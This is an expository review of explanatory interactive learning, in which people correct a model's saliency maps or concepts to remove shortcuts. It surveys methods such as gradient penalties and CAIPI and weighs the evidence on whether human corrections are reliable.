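# Reliability of human feedback on model explanations in interactive learning

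## How people correct a model through its explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, a person trains a machine-learning model by correcting its reasons as well as its answers. The model makes a prediction and displays an explanation, usually by highlighting the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction. The person marks any highlighted parts that should not have mattered, and the training software updates the model so that those parts matter less. Teso and Kersting (2018) introduced the method under this name in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) had already built an email sorter whose explanations people could correct, described in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*.

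People want to correct a model's reasons because it can reach right answers from bad evidence. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) recounts the case of a model that learned from hospital records to predict risk in pneumonia patients and treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did have better outcomes, but only because hospitals gave them better care from the start. Using the model to decide who needed care would have put asthmatic patients in danger. A doctor who saw the rule could quickly reject it, and explanatory interactive learning gives the doctor a way to do so, though the correction depends on the doctor marking the right part of the explanation.

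### The loop, step by step

Ross and colleagues also built a test case that later researchers kept reusing. They took MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and put a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so every 7 had a square of shade 80. In the test images, the shade was random. The square is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A small neural network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Without the squares, the same network scored 98% in training and 96% in testing.

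Suppose a person wants to repair that network. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, divide the work into selecting, explaining, obtaining feedback and revising. One round runs as follows, with prediction shown as a separate step.

1. The software selects an image from a pool, say a 7. It may choose at random, or it may choose an image on which the model is unsure, as in active learning, where the software asks people to label only the examples likely to teach the model most.
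2. The model predicts "7".
3. An explanation method produces a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. The grey square lights up and the strokes of the 7 hardly do.
4. The person sees that the answer is right and the highlighted region is irrelevant, and marks the square. The software stores this correction as a feedback mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 at each of the 16 marked pixels and a 0 everywhere else.
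5. The software retrains the model on the label and the mask, and the loop starts again. It stops when the budget of corrections runs out or the model is good enough.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a debugging session, in which a person works through a series of explanations, followed by an update step that uses all the feedback together. Teso and Kersting point out that a model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training and may draw the person's attention to irrelevant parts of an image. They suggest showing explanations only after some rounds of ordinary training.

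### Why labels are not enough

If the model labels the 7 as a 3, the person supplies the right label and the model is trained on it in the ordinary way. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, a later conference paper, Teso and Kersting do not ask the person to correct the explanation in this case, although they note that it must also be wrong. Correcting the model is harder when it gives the right label for the wrong reason, because the person's label would match the model's and add no information.

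Training changes a model in response to its error, and the standard measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. If the network gives a probability of 0.99 to the true label "7", the error is about 0.01, whether the network relied on the strokes or on the square. More images of the same kind do not help, because "shade 80 means 7" and "this shape means 7" both fit all of them.

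Ross's (2018) master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, borrows a parable about a father and son standing on a motorway bridge. The father calls out whenever a sports car passes. After ten minutes the boy says he has understood, and then shouts "sports car" at an old red Volkswagen Beetle because he thinks all sports cars are red. The father's labels were all correct, but he never gave a reason for them, and the cars that happened to pass did not rule out the boy's rule.

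Ross and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which two rules fit the labels equally well. Each image is a grid of 5 by 5 coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour, while in the other class neither condition holds. Each time they trained a network from a new random start, it learned the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. They had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, though 50 were enough when every training batch included some marked images.

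### What a person can correct

When the input is an image, people usually correct a saliency map. Some methods compute the map from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. LIME, the method that Teso and Kersting used, hides or alters parts of the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. Either way, the person sees a picture with some regions highlighted, which can be hard to give feedback on. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, give the example of a map that highlights a red sports car. The model may be responding to a car, to a sports car or to the colour red, and the map looks the same in each case. A grey square in a corner is about the easiest case, because the highlighted region contains nothing else.

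For text, the explanation can be a list of weighted words. Kulesza and colleagues built a prototype called EluciDebug that looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders. It displays the words behind each prediction, with more important words shown larger, and the user can add words, remove them or change their importance. Their example shows the advantage over labels. Alice wants Bob's messages about hockey in her sports folder and his messages about work in her project folder. If she only moves one hockey message to the sports folder, the program may learn to associate Bob with sports. If she raises the weight of "hockey", the program cannot make that mistake. Users can also make such a program worse, so Kulesza and colleagues made it a design principle that every change should be easy to undo.

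People can also correct concepts that have names. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of these concepts from the input, such as whether a knee x-ray shows a bone spur, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A person can therefore change the value of one concept, and the prediction changes accordingly. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the image, corrects that value and gets a new severity grade. In simulations of such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of a standard model.

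An edit like the radiologist's corrects one prediction but, unlike the retraining loop, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It also works only if the concepts represent what their names describe. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that they may not, since concepts traced back to the input did not correspond to anything there that meaningfully matched their names. A bottleneck also doesn't prevent shortcuts by itself. A digit classifier could have a concept called "horizontal top stroke" and still infer its value from the shade of the corner square. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such a model can score well on concept accuracy if the validation images share the shortcut.

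Researchers have since used language models to propose the concepts, as *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, and the newest versions let people edit plain words. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a classifier works from a written caption of the image. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But the experimenters took that concept from a ranked list for the true class. An editor who could always pick it would already know the correct class, so the gain is close to a best case.

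### Penalising the wrong gradient

Once the person has marked the square, the mark has to change the model. Ross and colleagues do this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. The loss then has three terms:

$$
\text{loss} = E + \lambda_1 R + \lambda_2 S
$$

$$
E = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}, \qquad R = \sum_{n,d} \left(m_{nd}\, g_{nd}\right)^2, \qquad S = \sum_i \theta_i^2
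$$

$$
\text{where}\quad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_{k} \log p_{nk}
$$

The letter *n* indexes the training images, *d* the pixels of an image (784 for MNIST) and *k* the classes (ten digits). $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image *n* shows digit *k* and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to digit *k* for that image. *E*, the "right answers" term, is the ordinary classification error from the 0.99 example above.

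The "right reasons" term, *R*, uses the person's feedback. The mask value $m_{nd}$ is 1 if the person marked pixel *d* of image *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The gradient $g_{nd}$ measures how much the model's log-probabilities, summed over the ten digits, change when the brightness $x_{nd}$ of that pixel rises slightly. Multiplying by $m_{nd}$ removes every unmarked pixel from *R*, and squaring penalizes a change in either direction. So the term is large when the model is sensitive to the grey square and zero when it is not. The number $\lambda_1$ sets the term's weight relative to getting the labels right. The last term, *S*, is the sum of the squares of the model's parameters $\theta_i$. It keeps the parameters small, which is a standard precaution against overfitting, and $\lambda_2$ sets its strength.

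An image without a mask adds nothing to the middle term of the loss, so a person can correct some images and skip the rest. When every square in the training set was marked, test accuracy returned to the level the network reaches on ordinary MNIST.

Developers normally choose a value like $\lambda_1$ by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if the held-out images contain the same shortcut, the check favours a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are of similar size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. If $\lambda_1$ is far too high, the model learns nothing from the labels and predicts at random. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked pixels because masks may be imprecise even when a person draws them, one of the few places where the early work allows for human error.

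### Adding counterexamples

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, changes the training data rather than the loss. For the marked 7, the software makes a few copies of the image, fills the square in each with random shades, and adds them to the training set with the label "7". Because the shade in these copies no longer correlates with the digit, a model that relies on it will misclassify some of them. More generally, the correction is the set *C* of components that the explanation presents as relevant and the person believes to be irrelevant. The software makes *c* altered copies for each component in *C*, which gives *c* × |*C*| new examples. It can randomise the component, change it to another value, or take the value from another example of the same class.

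Teso and Kersting explain why this works with a linear classifier, which scores an image as ⟨*w*, φ(*x*)⟩ + *b*, where φ(*x*) lists the image's features, *w* holds one weight per feature, and *b* is a constant. They assume a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples, so that the nearest examples of a class all get the same score. Take two of the altered copies, $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$, and suppose both are among the nearest. Subtracting one score from the other gives

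$$
\langle w,\ \varphi(\bar{x}_1) - \varphi(\bar{x}_2)\rangle = 0 .
$$

The copies differ only in the shade of the square. If the shade is a single feature, the equation can hold only when the weight of that feature is zero. Copies further from the boundary don't have this effect, so in practice the method pushes the weight towards zero but doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero.

They tested counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of clothing in ten classes, with the same kind of square in the corners. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections and rose to 82% with one counterexample per training image, 85% with three and 86% with five. The gradient penalty reached 85%. Counterexamples work with any model and any explanation method, whereas the penalty needs a model whose gradients the software can compute. But counterexamples take up extra storage and seem to demand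 more of the person. In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, the gradient penalty overcame the square with a few dozen masks, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

### Penalising wrong features or rewarding right ones

Both methods use marks on what the model should ignore. A person could instead mark what it should use, here the strokes of the 7, and a method called HINT trains on such marks. Its loss measures the average squared difference between the model's saliency map and the person's mask, which is now set to 1 on the relevant pixels. The loss therefore falls as the map gets closer to matching the digit.

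Ross and colleagues considered rewarding relevant features but decided against it. The gradient for a relevant pixel can properly be small, because small changes to any pixel barely affect the output of a model that is already highly confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. Friedrich and colleagues add that wrong reasons are usually easier to identify than right ones. Their results mostly favour penalizing wrong reasons. On Fashion-MNIST with squares, HINT left test accuracy at 58%, the same as without correction, while the gradient penalty raised it to 89%. On the digits, HINT raised accuracy from 79% to 97%. A model can learn to use the strokes and still rely on the square, and HINT's loss doesn't specifically target the square.

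Penalties can also fail, because they don't cover shortcuts that nobody has marked. Friedrich and colleagues found this in photographs of skin lesions, many of which contain coloured patches beside the lesion that correlate with the diagnosis. After they penalised the patches, the saliency maps highlighted a second, unmarked shortcut instead, the dark corners of the photographs. HINT's maps highlighted the lesion itself more reliably. No method improved test accuracy on these images, and Friedrich and colleagues recommend that future methods combine the two kinds of mark.

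A clean saliency map after retraining is weaker evidence of a successful correction than it seems. On the digits, Friedrich and colleagues found that the gradient penalty cut the highlighted share of the square to 0% when measured with the same gradient maps the penalty acts on, but only from 60% to 32% when measured with LIME. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) makes a related point, that small changes to an input can alter its explanation considerably, so existing methods train on an unreliable signal. Unless an explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what drove the prediction, even a careful person may correct the wrong thing.

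### The assumption of perfect corrections

Nearly all of these experiments involved no human corrections. Ross and colleagues had placed the squares themselves, so they could generate flawless masks with a program. Teso and Kersting gave a short questionnaire to 17 students, but their tests of learning used a simulated annotator whose corrections they "assumed to be correct and complete", meaning that it found every irrelevant component and marked nothing else. They note in a footnote that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts, and suggest giving the counterexamples less weight. In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues observed that earlier research had studied only correct feedback, and they added tests with faulty masks.

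In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) also used outlines from an existing dataset in place of feedback from users. They applied CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two to 1,830 photographs of people. In one setting, CAIPI raised the overlap between the model's saliency maps and the person's outline from 0.32 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy fell from 75% to 66%. The most accurate setting was less than a percentage point better than the uncorrected model. Even a perfect outline is a doubtful guide to what the model should use as evidence, because it includes clothing, one of the stereotyped cues that the researchers wanted the model to stop using.

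Real corrections can go wrong in several ways, and the digit classifier shows what each would do.

- A missed wrong reason. The person sees the highlighted square, notices that "7" is correct, and confirms. No mask enters the loss, and the image goes into the training set as one more example in which shade 80 means 7.
- A false alarm. The person marks something that the model was right to use, such as the top stroke of the 7. The penalty then makes the model less sensitive to that stroke, and CAIPI produces images labelled "7" with part of the 7 scrambled.
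- An imprecise or incomplete mark. The person has found the right region but covers half the square, or draws a box that takes in part of the digit. With half a mask, every counterexample still carries a strip of the original shade. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) adopts a training method that expects such marks, with inexact boundaries and missing areas. Boxes around relevant objects have a similar flaw, since they include background, and *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) finds that some losses push the model to highlight the whole box.
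- Inconsistency between people. Some people write a 7 with a bar through the stem. One annotator may treat the bar as evidence and another may mark it as irrelevant, and if both masks go into training, the model gets contradictory instructions about the same feature. Neither annotator need have been careless. *DUE* (2024) lists inconsistency beside inaccuracy and incompleteness as a known property of human marks.
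- Malice. Someone marks the strokes and spares the square on purpose, to damage the model or to protect a shortcut that suits them. Such a person can choose the images where a bad mask does most harm, which an honest mistake does only by accident. Dasgupta (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, accordingly treats adversarial errors and random errors as separate mathematical problems.

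Pesenti and colleagues used a task that can directly measure several of these failures. Participants saw a blurred photograph with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Confirming a misplaced box counts as missing a wrong reason, moving a correct one counts as a false alarm, and moving a misplaced one only near the face counts as an imprecise mark.

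## Two views of whether these corrections can be trusted

The favourable view of human corrections comes mainly from the people who built the methods (Kulesza and colleagues, and Teso, Kersting and their collaborators). The doubtful view draws on tests of explanation methods and on limitations that the builders listed in their own papers, and it isn't associated with any one group.

### What people know that the data leave out

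The case for trusting these corrections starts from a shortage of data. Kulesza and colleagues point out that Alice may have to wait months for enough labelled messages from Bob, and by then the hockey season may be over. A correction lets her tell the program what she knows immediately.

It can also be worth many labels. EluciDebug, the email sorter, uses a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how likely each word is to appear in each folder:

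$$
\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x \left(p_{xc} + F_{xc}\right)}
$$

Here $F_{nc}$ is the number of times word *n* occurs in messages labelled as folder *c*, and the sum runs over all words. The term $p_{nc}$ is normally 1, which keeps a word that has not yet appeared from getting a probability of zero. When a user makes a word more important, the software raises $p_{nc}$. Raising it from 1 to 10 has the same effect on the estimate as nine more occurrences of "hockey" in labelled messages, but Alice doesn't have to find and label those messages. Teso and colleagues claim more generally that a few explanations are often worth many labels.

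The last argument for trusting these corrections is that people give better feedback when they can see the model's reasons. Kulesza and colleagues cite earlier work in which users who understood a system better also controlled it better. Teso and Kersting add that an explanation draws attention to the parts of the input the model relies on, which are the parts that need checking. Users also have less to do, because they only respond to faults the model shows. Teso and colleagues think people are good at this work because explaining things is a normal part of how they teach each other.

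### Lay users and the email sorter

Kulesza and colleagues tested these claims on 77 people, none of whom had gone beyond an introductory programming course. Participants had 30 minutes to make a classifier as accurate as possible at sorting messages about hockey and baseball. The classifier began with five labelled messages on each sport, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled. Forty participants used the full prototype, with its explanations and editable word list, while the other 37 used a version that only let them label messages.

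People with the full prototype added an average of 34.5 words to the word list, adjusted the importance of 18.3, and removed 7.4 of the ten words the software had started with. The table gives the average results. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of messages put in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the classifier finds.

| | Labels only | Labels and word edits |
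|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Messages viewed | 296 | 151 |
| F1 with the prototype's word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 from the labels alone, using every word | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The people who could edit words built the better classifier with about a quarter of the labels. They also understood it 52% better and did not report a heavier workload. Most of the gain in understanding came from "subtle" words, which affected the predictions but had no obvious link to the topic.

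The fourth row complicates the result. The prototype normally used only a short list of words. When Kulesza and colleagues recomputed the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages and without participants' word edits, the labels-only group came out ahead. The other group's 47 labels alone scored 0.87 with the full vocabulary, about the same as the 0.85 that their labels and edits scored with the short list. The edits may mainly have made up for the prototype's short word list. The study better supports the claim about feedback quality, because for the same number of actions the labels-only group never did better than the other group, even when only labels counted. People who could see the classifier's reasons seem to have chosen more useful messages to label.

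The setting also made good corrections easier to give, because most adults can tell hockey words from baseball words, and a naive Bayes classifier is simple enough that the screen can show exactly how it works.

### A network that looked at the agar

Scientific images are a harder test. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise a fungal disease in sugar beet. They sprayed some plants with spores, cut small discs from the leaves of sprayed and healthy plants, and laid the discs on agar, a nutrient jelly. A hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths of light rather than three colours, produced 2,410 samples. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 99%, compared with 50% for guessing.

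The researchers were suspicious of that score. Saliency maps showed that for diseased samples the network relied on the agar around the leaf, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under healthy and diseased leaves reflected light differently, so the network could use it to classify laboratory samples, but this would not work in a farmer's field, where there is no agar.

A plant physiologist looked at the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers used this one decision to make a feedback mask for every image, with a 1 everywhere outside the leaf. They then retrained the network with the gradient penalty applied to its last convolutional layer instead of to the pixels. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, to 95%, and the saliency maps moved onto the leaf, often onto the disease spots.

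To check that the network had really changed, they replaced the background of the test images. When they filled it with the average of the training backgrounds, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. When they used the average of the whole training images, which made the agar look unfamiliar, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%.

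This is probably the best example of what a single piece of expert knowledge can do. It is much weaker evidence of how reliably experts supply that knowledge, because the researchers simulated the interaction. The physiologist didn't mark hundreds of images by hand, so she had no chance to miss one or mark it carelessly. The correction also failed on a second network, which used ordinary colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000 and could not get this network to ignore the background entirely. They think the colour images contain too little information about the disease for the network to manage without the agar.

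### Four premises behind every correction

Schramowski and colleagues say that their method relies on two assumptions, that the explanations are faithful and that the user's feedback is too. Doubters can break this down further. A correction does its job only if four things are true:

1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. The person notices the fault.
3. The person knows what the right reason would be, or at least that this one is wrong.
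4. The change carries over to new data.

Even if each premise is likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold can be low. If each of the four premises held for 90% of corrections, independently of the others, about 66% of corrections would work. At 80% each, about 41% would. These numbers are only an illustration, and the premises are unlikely to be independent, since a misleading saliency map also makes a fault harder to notice.

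### Correcting an explanation that is itself wrong

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models for which they knew what a faithful explanation would show. One task was estimating bone age from hand x-rays. For some models, they added a hospital tag to all the training images of one age group, making the tag a shortcut. They then added the tag to images that a model had placed in other groups and counted how many moved to the tagged group. They classed a model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every shortcut they tested.

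In tests of both kinds of model on tagged images, saliency methods could wrongly indicate that a normal model depended on the tag. A conscientious radiologist would then mark the tag as a wrong reason, but the correction would fix nothing because the model wasn't relying on the tag. Teso and colleagues make the general point that a supposed bug may be an artefact of the explanation, so asking people to fix it deceives them, wastes their effort and teaches the model nothing.

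The opposite error is more dangerous. If the digit classifier relies on the grey square while its saliency map highlights the strokes of the 7, even a careful person will confirm the explanation, and the classifier will keep relying on the square. More attention or expertise would not help, because the saliency map itself is wrong.

Teso and colleagues say some unfaithfulness is unavoidable. An explanation has to simplify to avoid overwhelming the reader, and the more faithful methods can be too slow for interactive use. Sampling also adds noise, so LIME can explain the same prediction differently on different runs. Teso and Kersting therefore ran it ten times and kept the components it picked most often.

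*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* suggests that people have difficulty learning from explanations that are only mostly right. In this 2026 experiment, participants saw explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and tried to predict an AI system's decisions, with feedback after each of 20 training trials. Only the group with fully correct explanations rose reliably above chance, and it did so by the seventh trial. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants predicted the system's decisions rather than correcting them. The result is still relevant to corrections, because people who can't tell what a model will do are badly placed to say what is wrong with it.

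This premise is easy to satisfy for a model like EluciDebug's, because the screen shows the actual words and weights that the classifier uses. It is harder to satisfy for a deep network, because every saliency map is an approximation.

### Noticing the fault

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether a classifier of dog breeds was fit to deploy, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw a saliency map, others saw a ranking of the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and others saw scores for named concepts. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible shortcuts. Only the concept scores helped people detect that a model relied on a shortcut, and only when they had been warned and the shortcut was visible.

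That last result is a problem for the favourable view, because a person who already knows about a shortcut has less need of an explanation to find it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a partly different conclusion. It proposes a score for how well an explanation method can reveal a shortcut that nobody has specified in advance, and argues that some methods may be effective. But a person can still miss the shortcut even when the explanation contains the information needed to find it.

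People can also miss a fault because they never see an example of it. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, argue that this is likely when the software chooses the examples. A model may be confidently wrong about whole regions of the data, and software that selects cases the model is unsure about is unlikely to choose examples from those regions. The person sees predictions and explanations that gradually improve, and concludes that the model is better than it is. Popordanoska and colleagues call this narrative bias.

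They demonstrated the bias with 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters. After 140 queries, the software was still querying the red clusters that the classifier had already learned and had ignored the rest. They measured the bias as the F1 score on the examples shown minus the F1 score on the test set, so a positive number means that the examples make the model look better than it is. Averaged over the session, the test set score was 0.52 and the bias was 0.34.

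How often this happens depends on the data. On 12 of 15 ordinary datasets, the same way of choosing examples made the classifier look slightly worse than it was, as expected when a procedure seeks out difficult cases. After the researchers planted clusters of serious, confident errors, it made the classifier look better than it was on all 15. Shortcuts may well behave like the planted errors. A network that has learned "shade 80 means 7" gives images with that shade a 0.99 probability of being a 7, so a search for uncertain cases would tend to miss them. Popordanoska and colleagues did not measure this, because most datasets do not record the correct explanation.

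They propose letting the person choose the examples, guided by a short set of rules that summarises the whole model. One rule, from a model of hepatitis patients, predicted death for patients aged between 38.5 and 48.5 whose level of a liver enzyme was above 73. A doctor can judge a rule like that quickly and give an example of a patient who contradicts it. On the red and blue points, the average F1 score rose to 0.70. However, the users were simulated, and rules take more effort to read than a single highlighted image. The rules also only summarise the model, so they may not represent it faithfully.

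### Knowing the right reason

The plant study shows that an expert's knowledge may not cover every case. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The others looked healthy, at least in ordinary colour, but the corrected network could still classify such samples, mainly from wavelengths outside the visible range. A physiologist looking at such a leaf cannot mark the pixels that show the disease. Schramowski and colleagues admit that "even scientific experts do not always know the reasons for predictions", and they call for research into the effects of wrong feedback.

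Schramowski and colleagues respond by asking the expert only what the network should not use. The physiologist couldn't say what it should use on a leaf without symptoms, but she could rule out the agar. Penalising wrong reasons works well when the shortcut is physically separate from the object, as agar is from a leaf. When the doubtful feature is inside the leaf, the expert lacks the knowledge to rule it out. They also found right and wrong reasons harder to define for text than for images.

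### Making the fix carry over

Even when the explanation is faithful and the person marks exactly the right thing, retraining can improve the explanation more than the model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this by placing pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and adding one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background that went with the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. They gave the training software a perfect outline of each garment. Methods that penalise or reward the explanation raised the share of the saliency map that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer matched the label rose by at most 1.6 points on average.

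Changing the training images worked better. When the network also trained on images of the garment alone, accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points on average, most clearly for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. The colour cast was harder to remove because it also covers the garment, so no outline can separate the two. Even these modest gains are somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on test images with random shortcuts, which someone whose data all contained the shortcut could not do.

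The effect of corrections also depends on the type of model. Teso and Kersting gave corrections to two versions of a linear classifier on the grid of coloured pixels that two different rules could explain. One version favoured solutions that use few features, and the corrections clearly steered it towards the rule the researchers had chosen. The other spread its weight over many features, and the same corrections had little effect on it.

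The plant study is evidence for trusting these corrections, since the rise from 50% to 82% shows a real change in what the network used. But the test altered the same background that the masks had covered, and it did not include leaves from another laboratory or a field.

### Is it a chain or a loop?

The builders of these systems reasonably answer that nobody has to get a correction right the first time. EluciDebug shows the effect of every change immediately and has unlimited undo, and in explanatory interactive learning people get another chance in the next round. Popordanoska and colleagues found some support for this view in simulations, where a user who often failed to pick the worst rule still trained a classifier nearly as good as an attentive user's.

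I think the answer addresses only some of the premises. Repetition helps with a slip of attention or a badly drawn mask, but it does little about an explanation that misleads in the same way every time, or a person who is sure of the wrong reason. An undo button helps only someone who can tell that the last change did harm, which is difficult if the test images contain the same shortcut. Teso and colleagues also worry that noise in an explanation can do more damage than noise in a label, because an explanation conveys more, so the argument that a correction is worth many labels also applies to bad corrections.

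### It may depend on the task and the interface

A more modest view, between these two, is that corrections are reliable in some settings and unreliable in others. The interface clearly affects how well people notice errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checking the step-by-step reasoning of language models identified the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time when they saw the reasoning as an interactive graph, and 66.1% of the time when they saw it as ordinary text. The participants were checking answers and did not retrain anything, but 19 points is a large gap for a change in presentation.

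*Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes a system that learns activities from a user's narrated demonstrations and then presents what it has learned in the same form. Twenty people taught and corrected it, most of them in a single round, and 18 found correcting it easy. The completeness of the learned programs rose by 16.68% on average, but the benefit varied widely from case to case (standard deviation 18.52).

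Some tasks have a correct answer, such as drawing a box around a face, while others depend on what the user wants, such as choosing which emails go in a folder for interesting messages. Pesenti and colleagues studied a task of the first kind and found the feedback "generally satisfactory" across 713 participants. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why giving feedback lowered people's opinion of a system in some studies and raised it in others. The distinction may also explain part of the disagreement about reliability, because a radiologist can be mistaken about a bone in a way that Alice can hardly be about which messages she wants in which folder.

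### Where the views part

Most of the dispute comes down to questions of fact:

1. Do lay users notice wrong reasons, and do they mark them accurately when they do?
2. Do domain experts do better, or does their knowledge run out in the cases where the model most needs it?
3. How often do competent people disagree about the right reasons? If they often do, some corrections will conflict even when everybody is careful.
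4. How much accuracy does a model lose when a known share of its simulated corrections is wrong?
5. Do models improve when real users' corrections retrain them? Kulesza and colleagues' participants improved theirs, but the same paper cites earlier studies in which users' feedback made predictions worse.
6. How much harm can the worst possible corrections do, including malicious ones?
7. Does seeing an explanation change the labels people give, for instance by anchoring them to the model's answer, and what does it do to their trust and workload?
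8. Does the act of correcting a model change how far people trust it, whether or not the model has improved?

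## Whether lay users notice and fix wrong reasons

Lay users correct a wrong explanation fairly well when they have been told the right reason and the error is easy to see. They do much worse when they have to discover a shortcut that nobody has mentioned. With the digit classifier, an experimenter could set the easier task by telling people that only the strokes matter and asking them to move any highlight that falls elsewhere. The harder task would be to look through a set of saliency maps and decide whether the model is fit to use. Most experiments test only one of these tasks, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

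### Moving a box onto a face

In two experiments, Pesenti and colleagues gave 713 people the easier task. Participants had six seconds per image to confirm a box or drag it onto a blurred face. Every photograph contained a face, so the classifier's answer was always right and only its reason could be wrong.

The researchers had in fact placed the boxes themselves, without a classifier. In the sessions they compared, 60% of the boxes were exactly on the face, and the rest were either a quarter on it or completely off it. People in pilot studies had found half of the images easy and half difficult. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and offered them the chance of a £10 bonus to encourage them to concentrate.

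Accuracy in these experiments means the share of the true face area that the participant's final box covered, not the share of correct answers. The table compares participants' scores with the score of a hypothetical person who confirmed every box, calculated from the number of boxes of each kind.

| | Experiment 1 (359 people) | Confirming every box | Experiment 2, second session (354 people) | Confirming every box |
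|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Misplaced boxes | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Easy images | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Difficult images | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Participants clearly noticed misplaced boxes, and their corrections raised coverage of the face from 0.13 to 0.69 in the first experiment. But coverage by boxes that were already correct fell from 1.00 to 0.80, entirely because some participants dragged them off the face. This happened mostly on difficult images, where coverage fell to 0.67, compared with 0.92 on easy images.

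On difficult images, the false alarms cancelled out the repairs, so participants' corrections located the faces no better than the boxes they were supposed to be correcting. Participants scored 0.62, slightly less than they would have scored by confirming everything, and the second experiment gave much the same result. Pesenti and colleagues don't make this comparison. They call the feedback generally satisfactory, which fits the easy images well but not the difficult ones.

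Whether corrections help also depends on how good the model already is. In the first experiment, participants lost 0.20 on the average correct box and gained about 0.56 on the average misplaced one. If *c* is the share of boxes that are correct to begin with, losses and gains balance when

$$
0.20\,c = 0.56\,(1 - c), \qquad \text{so} \quad c \approx 0.74 .
$$

If more than about three quarters of the boxes had been right at the start, these participants would have made the set worse, assuming they treated a better model's boxes the same way. They might well have left more of those boxes alone. The researchers added a time limit and heavy blur to keep the task from being trivial, and these also led to more errors than unhurried work would. Still, a model is supposed to improve with each round, so hasty corrections may do more harm in a late round than in the first.

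### First impressions of the model

People in interactive learning see many explanations in a row, and the order could affect their judgment. Psychologists call this an order effect. People who see a model do well early may judge its later mistakes less harshly, while those who see it fail early may distrust it even after it improves.

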